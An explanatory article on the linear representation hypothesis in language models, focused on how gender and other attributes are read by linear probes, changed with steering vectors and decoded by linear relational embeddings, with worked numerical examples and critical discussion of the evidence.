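# Linear representations of gender and other attributes in language models

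## Subjects, attributes and hidden states

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It computes a million or more intermediate numbers along the way, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Many of them assume that a model represents the properties of whatever the text mentions, such as the gender linked to a name or the capital of a country, in a form that a linear function can extract. A linear function multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using that phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

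In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested a more specific version of the idea. For each type of fact, they fitted one linear map from the subject to the model's answer and counted how often the map gave the same answer as the full model. Agreement was high for some types of fact and close to zero for others. Researchers still dispute what this agreement means, partly because they use "linear" for several different claims.

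### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. Each token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a name is often split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, which is split into the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea.

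The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. At each position, attention adds information from other positions, which can only be earlier ones in a model that writes from left to right. Each layer also adds the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that Hernandez and colleagues mainly used, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025). A prompt of ten tokens therefore produces 280 hidden states.

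For the prediction itself the model uses only one of them, the final-layer state at the last position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the step: the output layer multiplies that state by a matrix holding one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token t has score z(t), then

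p(t) = exp(z(t)) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens).

Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "trumpet", 2 for "guitar" and 0 for "drums". Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so their probabilities are roughly 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent. Softmax never changes the ranking, and Hernandez and colleagues compare only the top token. They also check only the first token of an answer, so "Wash" may count as correct when the full answer is "Washington".

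### Relations and prompt templates

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The object is an attribute of the subject. To get the object from a model, they use a prompt template, which is text with a gap for the subject, such as "[subject] plays the". With Miles Davis in the gap, the next token should be "trumpet", and with Carol Jantsch it should be "tuba". The wording around the gap stays the same, so any difference between the two answers has to come from the subject.

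A gender relation has the same form. The dataset that Hernandez and colleagues built includes the triple (doctor, has gender, man), which they categorize under implicit biases. A template for it might be "By gender, a typical [subject] is a". The dataset has 47 relations, each with 19 to 994 subject-object pairs. Before testing a model, they drop the pairs for which its answer differs from the listed object. This removes errors about Miles Davis, but for the doctor it removes cases in which the model does not share the listed stereotype.

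### Why researchers read the subject's last token

The name of a subject such as Pietro Mennea is split into four tokens, so it has four hidden states at every layer, and a researcher has to choose which one to read. The state at "Piet" cannot contain anything about "Mennea", because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The state at "nea" is the first that can draw on the whole name.

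Experiments also support this argument from the architecture. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring a single hidden state to its original value. Restoring the state at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

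Geva and colleagues examined what the hidden state at a subject's last token contains. They passed hidden states from GPT-2 and GPT-J through the output layer as though they were final states, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Averaging the initial vectors of the subject's tokens gave only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. For Joe Montana, the tokens from layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The measure is loose, since a word from a paragraph about Montana need not name one of his attributes, but the large increase indicates that most of what the state holds about the subject is added in the early and middle layers.

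*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the noise-and-restore experiment on four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The subject's last token again stood out, in the early to middle layers. These models normally let every position attend to every other, so one-way attention is probably not the whole explanation. All of these experiments used factual statements, so it is an extrapolation to assume that the same position is right for the gender linked to an occupation, though a one-token subject like "doctor" has only one position.

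### A linear probe with numbers

The usual tool for reading a hidden state is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a label from hidden states. It has one weight for each number in the state, plus a constant, and it computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the state, w the list of weights and b the constant. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other.

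The example below uses four names with invented hidden states of two numbers each, instead of 4,096. A probe with weights (1, −1) and constant −1 classifies all four names correctly.

| Name | Label | State | Probe score | First number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | woman | (3, 1) | 3 − 1 − 1 = +1 | 3 |
| Maria | woman | (5, 3) | 5 − 3 − 1 = +1 | 5 |
| Peter | man | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
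| Paul | man | (3, 3) | 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 | 3 |

A fifth name at (6, 3) scores +2, so the probe labels it "woman". Accuracy on names outside the training set is the meaningful test, because with 4,096 weights and only 19 names, some probe will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels were random.

A direction is a vector in the same space as the hidden states, and how far a state lies along it serves as a measure of the attribute. One common way to find a gender direction is to subtract the average state of one group from that of the other. Here the women average (4, 2) and the men (2, 2), so the difference is (2, 0). Adding it to Peter's state gives exactly Anna's, and adding it to Paul's gives Maria's. The same direction can't be used to read gender, because it measures only the first number, which is 3 for both Anna and Paul. The probe's weights, (1, −1), can be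 used to read gender but don't turn one name's state into another's. Adding them to Peter's state gives the state (2, 0), which the probe labels "woman" but which doesn't belong to any name in the table.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a difference between states and a list of probe weights are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If someone doubles the first number in every state, a difference of (2, 0) becomes (4, 0), while weights of (1, −1) must become (½, −1) to give the same scores. Using a difference between states as probe weights, or the reverse, therefore requires an extra assumption.

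### Three claims, and the question of use

The weakest linearity claim is that a linear classifier can recover the attribute. It requires only that some weights and a constant separate the labels at a given layer for a given set of subjects.

The claim that a single direction represents an attribute is stronger than the claim that the representation is linear. If one direction is enough, the same vector should lead from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman", and position along it should fully specify the attribute. A representation can be linear without meeting these conditions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up a plane, and no single direction in that plane captures their order. Yao and colleagues count such a case as linear but not one-dimensional.

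Hernandez and colleagues tested whether, for a given relation, one linear map turns any subject into its answer. The map, called a linear relational embedding (LRE), takes the subject's hidden state s and returns W s + b, an estimate of the final state from which the model produces its answer. They compute W and b from the model's derivatives at a few example subjects. In GPT-J, W has more than 16 million entries, while a probe has 4,096 weights. W must also do more than a probe, since it has to map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch to "tuba", out of a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

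For gender the gap between a probe and an LRE is much narrower. Say only "woman" and "man" compete for the top place, and call their vectors in the output layer u₁ and u₂. Leaving aside a normalization step before the output, the LRE answers "woman" whenever

(u₁ − u₂) · (W s + b) > 0.

The left side is a weighted sum of the numbers in s plus a constant, so it is a linear probe. If an LRE gets gender right, then a linear classifier can recover gender from s. But a successful probe doesn't imply a successful LRE, because the probe's weights can have nothing to do with how the model gets from subject to answer. A relation with two possible answers is also the easiest kind for a linear map to get right, and random guessing would be correct about half the time on a balanced set.

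Researchers also differ on how close the match has to be. Hernandez and colleagues require only that the map and the model agree on the top token. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, require a linear function of the subject's state to reproduce the model's probabilities for all the relevant answers. A map that gives "woman" 60 percent where the model gives it 95 percent fails this stricter test, though both rank "woman" first. Under both definitions, the map has to reproduce the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

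None of this shows whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a probe's high accuracy shows a correlation between states and labels, and is no evidence that the model draws on the information. A probe may well be able to recover from the state at "Davis" that Miles Davis was a man, but the model hardly needs this to produce "trumpet". In the example with invented names, if the later layers used only the first number in each state, the model could not distinguish Anna from Paul, but the probe would still score four out of four. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses whether information can be recovered with whether the model uses it, and they want every claim to specify which one it is about. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

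### What the gender labels record

"Gender" in this literature nearly always means a label with two values, but what the label records varies from study to study. Sometimes it records grammatical gender, which need not have anything to do with people, as with the feminine Spanish noun "mesa" (table). *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) estimates its direction from nouns for inanimate things, then separately tests how well the method preserves gender in words for people, using 100 occupation pairs per language, such as "actor" and "actriz" in Spanish. Sometimes the label records a biographical fact, such as whether a particular athlete is a man or a woman. Often it records a stereotype, such as the association of "doctor" with "man". No fact makes "man" the right answer for "doctor", so accuracy on that relation measures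 agreement with a common association.

The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues has four gender relations, all in its bias category. They link gender to occupations (19 pairs), first names (19), personal characteristics (30) and university degrees (38). Many first names are strongly associated with one gender, but they don't determine the gender of the people who have them. Christ and colleagues later added relations for actors, authors, athletes, scientists and fictional characters, with "woman" and "man" as the only answers. In GPT-J, the gender relations split into two groups, one for occupations, degrees and characteristics and the other for named individuals, although Christ and colleagues had expected them all to behave as one group.

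A small change in how an attribute is labelled can greatly affect how accurately a linear probe detects it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy. With the same model and board, but with pieces labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at one of the middle layers was 99 percent. Success with "king" and "queen" is therefore weak evidence about the gender that a model links to "nurse", even if papers on both call the attribute gender.

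## The view that gender and other attributes are directions

Researchers described gender as a direction several years before the first transformer, based on word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Much of the view's appeal to its supporters is practical. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that if attributes are directions, simple linear algebra is enough to both interpret and control a model.

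### Word vectors

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from a neural language model that learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, the difference between "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between "car" and "cars". They used this to solve analogies. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", they computed

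y = x(woman) − x(man) + x(king)

and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For this question, y lies very close to "queen".

That is a single example. The main test consisted of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", and none about gender. The largest vectors, with 1,600 numbers each, gave the right word for 39.6 percent of the questions. Guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would succeed a small fraction of a percent of the time, so the constant difference is a real regularity. It still gave the wrong word more often than the right one, and accuracy ranged from 62.2 percent for verbs to 23.9 percent for adjectives.

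Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied gender in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They used a public set of word vectors learned from Google News, with 300 numbers each, and scaled every vector to length 1. They chose ten word pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male.

They first tested each pair separately. Crowd workers supplied 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". A word counted as female if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he". With vectors of length 1, this is the same as asking whether

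w · (she − he) > 0,

so the rule is a linear classifier that needed no training. It was right for 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotypical ones. The pair Mary/John did worse on the definitional words, at 75 percent.

The ten differences don't all point the same way, partly because some of the words have other meanings. "Man" is also an exclamation, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined the pairs instead of relying on one. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, whereas for ten random vectors the shares decline gradually. They scaled this top direction to length 1 and called it the gender direction g, so w · g measures how far a word's vector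 w lies along it. They wanted to subtract g from words that ought to be neutral.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the average size of w · g over 327 occupations was 0.08, which they regard as substantial. Vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, so most occupations lie only a little further along g than expected by chance. The order of the occupations is better evidence. When they were ranked along the difference between "she" and "he", "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. The ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, and 0.81 with the ranking from a second set of word vectors, produced by a different algorithm from different text.

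A word's position along g does not fully specify its gender. "Queen" and "nurse" both fall on the female side, although only "queen" is female by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to learn another direction to separate words gendered by definition from the rest. The word "male" also falls on the female side of zero, though less far along than "female", so zero is not a neutral point.

### Entities in language models

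A transformer's hidden states depend on the surrounding text, so the view has to cover attributes that an entity acquires partway through a story. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested this with BART and T5, two transformers from around 2020. They gave the models short texts from two datasets, one in which a player moves objects around rooms and one in which someone drains, pours and mixes beakers of coloured liquid. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is now empty, though the text doesn't state this.

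A linear classifier was trained to tell which propositions about an entity were true from the hidden states at mentions of that entity. With T5, it got every proposition right for 96.9 percent of entities in the game and 75.5 percent of beakers. The best baseline that didn't use the model reached 81.8 and 62.7 percent, and the same classifier on an untrained network reached 74.5 and 64.9 percent. T5 therefore beat the stronger baseline by 15.1 points in the game and 10.6 points for beakers, but most of the score in both cases is available without a trained model.

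Li and colleagues also copied hidden states between two texts, one in which the first beaker is emptied and one in which the second is. They took the second beaker's states from the text where it is emptied and put them into the other text. If T5 relies on those states, it should then write as if both beakers were empty. Of the instructions it wrote, 75.4 percent were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unaltered texts. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in these states, but the experiment swapped whole states, so it can't show that the information lies along a direction.

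In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) used explicit directions in GPT-J. Their method, REMEDI, averages the model's hidden states over a phrase such as "plays the oboe". A learned linear map, the same for all phrases in an experiment, turns this average into a direction d. Adding d to the hidden state of "John" should make the model more likely to continue "John went to work at" with "the concert hall".

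One test of REMEDI used people identified only by first name. Given a sentence from someone's biography, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first out of 28 for 55 percent of people. Adding the direction REMEDI computed from that same sentence raised this to 71 percent. When the biography was left out of the prompt, adding the direction raised accuracy from 5 percent to 66 percent.

The same directions can serve as probes. If the state of "London Bridge" has a larger dot product with the direction for "is located in Arizona" than with the one for "is located in London", the prediction is that the model will get the location wrong. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.26 with the model's errors, while a classifier trained directly on such errors reached 0.93. So the directions were good for changing attributes but poor for reading them. This fits Yao and colleagues' point that a vector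 to add to a state is a different object from a list of probe weights.

Hernandez and colleagues cite these two works in their paper on linear maps when they state that attributes of entities can be linearly decoded. The two works support this claim, but indirectly. Their main experiments concerned beakers, chests, occupations and assorted facts, and did not test gender. The 2021 work also covered only what a text describes, not the information a model already has about someone like Miles Davis.

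Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through the Llama-2 models, took the hidden state at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the regression explained 91.1 percent of the variance for places not used to fit it. For the years in which historical figures died, a linear regression explained 83.5 percent. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, explained 92.6 and 83.9 percent. This comparison is probably the best argument in the probing literature that an attribute is linear, because the flexible probe should have done much better if the model stored location nonlinearly. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the model adds location to a place's hidden state whether or not the text requires it.

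Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. The model might have a separate direction for each country and no representation of location at all. The probe could then learn the coordinates of each country and predict that every place is at the centre of its country. To test this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164, where random predictions would give 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to others but at the wrong coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location. The same test can't be used on a gender probe, because a gender label with two values has no comparable geometry.

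### The hypothesis in mathematical form

People who say that gender is a direction may mean that pairs such as woman/man and queen/king differ by the same vector, that a linear probe can measure gender, or that adding a vector changes gender and nothing else. Park and colleagues worked out how these claims are related.

They begin with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in the attribute. Write λ for the final hidden state and γ(t) for the output layer's vector for token t, so that the token's score is λ · γ(t). When one divides the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the sum in the softmax formula cancels, leaving

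log [p(queen) / p(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If every male/female pair differs by a positive multiple of one vector g, the right-hand side is a positive number times λ · g. The vector that the pairs share therefore also measures how strongly the model favours the feminine word in any pair. This follows from the form of the output layer, so it needs no experiment.

Steering means changing the output by adding a vector to the state. To steer gender, the vector has to make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making the French "roi" more likely relative to "king". Its dot product with the gender direction g must be positive, and its dot product with the direction of any attribute that can vary independently of gender must be zero. For illustration, suppose g is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1).

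| Vector added to the state | Change in gender score | Change in French score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

The vector (1, 0) measures gender, but adding it also pushes the model towards French. Adding (1, −1) changes only gender. The same vector could measure gender and change it without affecting language only if the gender and language directions were at right angles.

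Training does not determine whether gender and other attributes are directions. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every final state by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all scores and probabilities unchanged, but it can change the angles between directions to almost anything. The ordinary cosine between two attribute directions therefore has no guaranteed meaning. Parallel vectors remain parallel under this transformation, so if all the gender pairs share a direction, they still share one afterward. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models that produce the same probabilities or in none. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which transformations of this kind they ignore.

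As a solution, Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product of u and v with u · (M v), where the matrix M makes the product zero for attributes that can vary independently. They call this a causal inner product and prove that, if there are enough such attributes, M turns the measuring vector into the steering vector. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same step as a change of coordinates that puts states and token vectors in a shared space, where the ordinary dot product is enough.

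To estimate M for a real model, they assume that independent attributes are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a random word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then set M to the inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix, though they acknowledge that other choices would also satisfy their conditions.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested this view on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 contrasts, each a set of word pairs. Male/female had only 11 pairs, such as actor/actress, because both words had to be single tokens, and "princess", for example, is two. In 26 of the 27 contrasts, the difference between the words in a pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception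 was thing/part, with pairs like bus/seats. Country/capital, with pairs like Austria/Vienna, was one of the successes. Its shared vector represents the relation between a country and its capital, since the vector is the same for every country while the capitals differ.

Gender steering worked on the prompt "Long live the". The model's top token was at first "king". As the researchers added more of the gender vector, it became "Queen" and then "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed, so the vector had little effect on capitalization. With the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token became "woman", and "queen" came second. To test measurement, the researchers used the French-to-Spanish direction, which separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. They included the gender direction only as a control,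 and it did not separate the passages, as expected. The claim about measuring gender therefore depends on the theorem rather than on an experiment.

Critics have questioned how strong the geometric evidence is. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles Park and colleagues observed appear almost everywhere, including where the theory says they should not. Two random vectors with 4,096 numbers each are nearly at right angles anyway, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the angles. However, the choice of inner product does seem to matter in some models. The ordinary dot product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 but failed to reflect meaning in Google's smaller Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked.

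Relying on word pairs also limits which attributes the theory can handle. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that a single pair can correspond to several concepts, and that a concept such as truthfulness has no obvious pair of words. Lee and colleagues give the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of something models represent that has no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park et al., extended the theory to features such as "is an animal" and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts. Gender, as researchers usually label it, has two values and many word pairs, so it suits the original theory about as well as any attribute could.

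The theorems apply only to the final state, which is a more serious limitation for questions about people. Park and colleagues leave the earlier layers to future work. So the theory doesn't cover the hidden state at "Davis" halfway through the model, and we need experiments to find out whether a linear function can read gender there.

### Probes for people in images and for chat users

Linear gender probes on hidden states are often more than 90 percent accurate. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) used such a probe to cross-check another method. A vision-language model turns an image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch, and processes them in the same layers as text. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 200 examples from images of people whose gender was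 visible. They split the examples into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The probe was 97 percent accurate at layer 4 and 94.5 percent accurate at layer 16, a difference of five examples.

They then applied the probe to images of workers whose gender was hidden, such as figures without faces. These images have no correct answer, so they compared the probe's output with their main measure, which needs no training on labelled images. It maps the state at each image patch into the space of word vectors and counts the male and female words among the 20 nearest gendered words. The correlation was 0.52. The two methods evidently pick up some of the same information, but the probe's output is much less certain on ambiguous images than on clear ones, where it is nearly perfect. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the probe's reliance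 on overt cues that the ambiguous images lack.

In a steering experiment, adding an image-derived female direction to a model's middle layers changed its default answer from male to female, while adding a random vector of the same size did not. Such evidence is important for the directional view, especially because these models often answer "male" for images whose internal states lean female.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for attributes of its user. They wanted to show users what the model had inferred about them and let them change those inferences. Real conversations with labelled users were hard to find, so the researchers used language models to generate conversations instead. The gender dataset had 2,400 conversations, and half of the instructions for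 generating them took the form "this human user is a male". GPT-4's labels matched the intended gender in 93 percent of the conversations. The researchers dropped a non-binary category after finding that non-binary gender was confused with sexual orientation in the generated conversations.

They trained two kinds of probe. For reading probes, they appended "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and used the hidden state at the last token. For control probes, they used the hidden state at the end of the user's last message. To test steering, they asked 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and added the probe's weights to the hidden states in one direction or the other. They counted steering as successful if GPT-4 could tell which reply was meant for which kind of user.

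*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later repeated the classification from the wording of the conversations alone, without using the model's hidden states.

| Attribute | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy | Accuracy from wording alone | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 80% | 93% |
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 90% | 100% |
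| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 93% | 97% |

Chen and colleagues took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that the model represents its user. They noted that accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggested to them that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But the wording of the conversations predicts every attribute about as well as the reading probes do, and slightly better than the control probes do. The accuracies therefore can't establish that the model represents its user, as *How High Is 0.6?* concludes, but they don't rule it out either. To find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

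The steering results are harder to explain by wording, because the replies change while the input text stays the same. When Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before. The control probes were less accurate than the reading probes but steered better on all four attributes, so accuracy was a poor guide to which direction affects the model's replies. Successful steering shows only that the later layers respond to an added vector. It doesn't show whether the model places men and women at different points along that direction during an ordinary conversation.

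## The view that a relation is a linear map, and how templates test it

A direction suits an attribute with two values, such as gender, better than a relation such as "plays the instrument". A musician may play any of many instruments, and adding one vector to a state does not determine which one. Treating each relation as a linear map removes this limit.

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts Using Linear Relational Embedding*, treated relations as linear maps long before the transformer. They represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a person's vector by the matrix for "has mother", for example, should give roughly the vector of that person's mother. They learned both the vectors and the matrices from scratch, adjusting them until the products were close to the vectors of the right concepts. They wanted to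 infer facts missing from the training data, and Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, reported that the method generalized better on a family relationships task than any previously published one. The original version could not properly handle questions with several correct answers, which they later addressed in an extended version.

Hernandez and colleagues took over the name and added an offset, so that

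o ≈ W s + b,

where s is the subject's hidden state and o the final state. Their question was different, though. Paccanaro and Hinton built a system in which relations were matrices. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a model that had only learned to predict text behaves as if it contained such matrices.

The constant difference between word vectors is a special case of this formula, in which W leaves the state unchanged and b is added to it. Adding the same vector to every state preserves the differences between states, so two trumpeters would end up as far apart as they began. A matrix can remove most of those differences and keep only information about the instrument. Hernandez and colleagues tried the addition-only version as a baseline, and it matched the model less often than the full formula did. The offset b matters less for relations between forms of a word, where *Linear Relational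 Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that W alone did nearly as well as W and b together.

### The dataset and the prompts

The dataset has four categories of relations. Hernandez and colleagues took the factual relations from Wikidata and an earlier dataset by Meng and colleagues, and wrote the others themselves.

| Category | Relations | Subject-object pairs | Pairs GPT-J answered correctly |
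|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 |
| Bias (includes gender) | 7 | 213 | 96 |

The record for each relation contains its pairs and one or more templates. For capitals, one template is "The capital of [subject] is" and another is "What is the capital of [subject]? It is the city of". For occupations, the templates include "[subject] works professionally as a" and "By profession, [subject] is a".

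A template alone often doesn't make clear what kind of answer should follow. After "Miles Davis plays the", a model could reasonably continue with "role" or "first". Hernandez and colleagues therefore show the model what kind of answer to give by putting completed examples of the same relation before the question. To ask which sport Lionel Messi plays, they first give the model "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" and "Roger Federer plays the sport of tennis", each on its own line.

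For each relation, they computed the map from eight randomly drawn pairs and tested it on the remaining subjects, keeping only those for which the model gave the listed object. They repeated this 24 times with different draws and averaged the results. Eight was the largest number of pairs that fitted in the memory of one of their graphics cards, and for most relations the scores levelled off after about five.

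This procedure leaves very few test cases for gender. The relation between first names and gender has 19 pairs, of which 11 remain after the draw. GPT-J answered all 11 correctly in every trial, so a single disagreement between the map and the model changes the score by nine percentage points. Averaging over 24 draws reduces the effect of an unlucky draw, but every draw comes from the same 19 names. For the other two relations, GPT-J gave the listed gender for an average of 9.6 of the 11 remaining occupations and 15.9 of the 22 remaining personal characteristics.

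The examples in the prompt come before the subject, so the subject's hidden state could already reflect which relation the prompt is about. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by applying their maps to hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject. The maps agreed with the model about as well, which suggests that they rely mainly on information the model encodes about the subject itself.

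### Getting the map from the model's derivatives

Hernandez and colleagues call the model's computation from the subject's state, s, to the final state, o, the function F. The rest of the prompt stays fixed, so F takes the 4,096 numbers in s and returns the 4,096 numbers in o. F as a whole is far from linear because it includes many layers of attention and feed-forward networks. But any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point, just as a curve lies close to its tangent there.

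The matrix that plays the part of the tangent's slope is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final state changes as the j-th number in the subject's state changes. If J is the Jacobian at an example subject with state s₀, then for states near s₀

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀).

Multiplying this out gives J s plus a constant, F(s₀) − J s₀, which is already the form W s + b. One prompt is therefore enough to produce a complete map. It may fit only subjects similar to the example, however, so Hernandez and colleagues average over the eight examples:

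W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ)

For each example they use a prompt in which the other seven appear as completed facts.

Computing a full Jacobian takes one pass through the model for each number in the hidden state. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, instead compute the product J s directly, which takes only a few passes and is enough to predict answers.

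Averaging over eight examples gives an unbiased estimate of the map if the model computes W s + b plus an error, and if both the error and its derivative average to zero across subjects. Hernandez and colleagues state this assumption. If the model instead computes the relation differently for each subject, the Jacobians from the eight examples have little in common, and their average should predict poorly for other subjects.

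### Faithfulness

To use the map, Hernandez and colleagues pass its output through the model's own output layer, which I will write as D, and take the token with the highest score. Faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which this token is the same as the model's:

faithfulness = (number of test subjects with top token of D(LRE(s)) = top token of D(F(s))) / (number of test subjects).

The comparison covers the entire vocabulary, so a map for a gender relation can give "man", "person" or a nonsensical token when the correct answer is "woman".

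Only the first token of each answer counts, so some relations are easier than they look. The dataset lists 69 universities, but their names begin with only 37 different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, largely because so many start with "University of". The names of the 968 fathers begin with 400 different tokens. The gender relations don't have this problem, since each answer has its own first token. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a map can also score well if it and the model keep returning the same default token.

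### Why the map needs a scaling factor

The averaged Jacobian systematically underestimates how much the final state changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues connect this with layer normalization, which rescales a state to a standard size before the next part of the model uses it. Because of this rescaling, the size of a change in s does not carry over directly to the size of the change in o, so the Jacobian can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong.

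To measure the error for four relations, they moved in a straight line from one subject's state to another's, added up the model's derivatives along the way, and compared the total with the change that W predicted. The actual change was 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes and their sports, 3.1 times for objects and their categories, 4.2 times for capitals, and 4.3 times for first names and birthplaces. So the assumption that errors average out does not hold for the derivatives, which are too small at the subjects themselves and larger somewhere between them.

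The remedy is to multiply the matrix by a constant β greater than 1:

LRE(s) = β W s + b.

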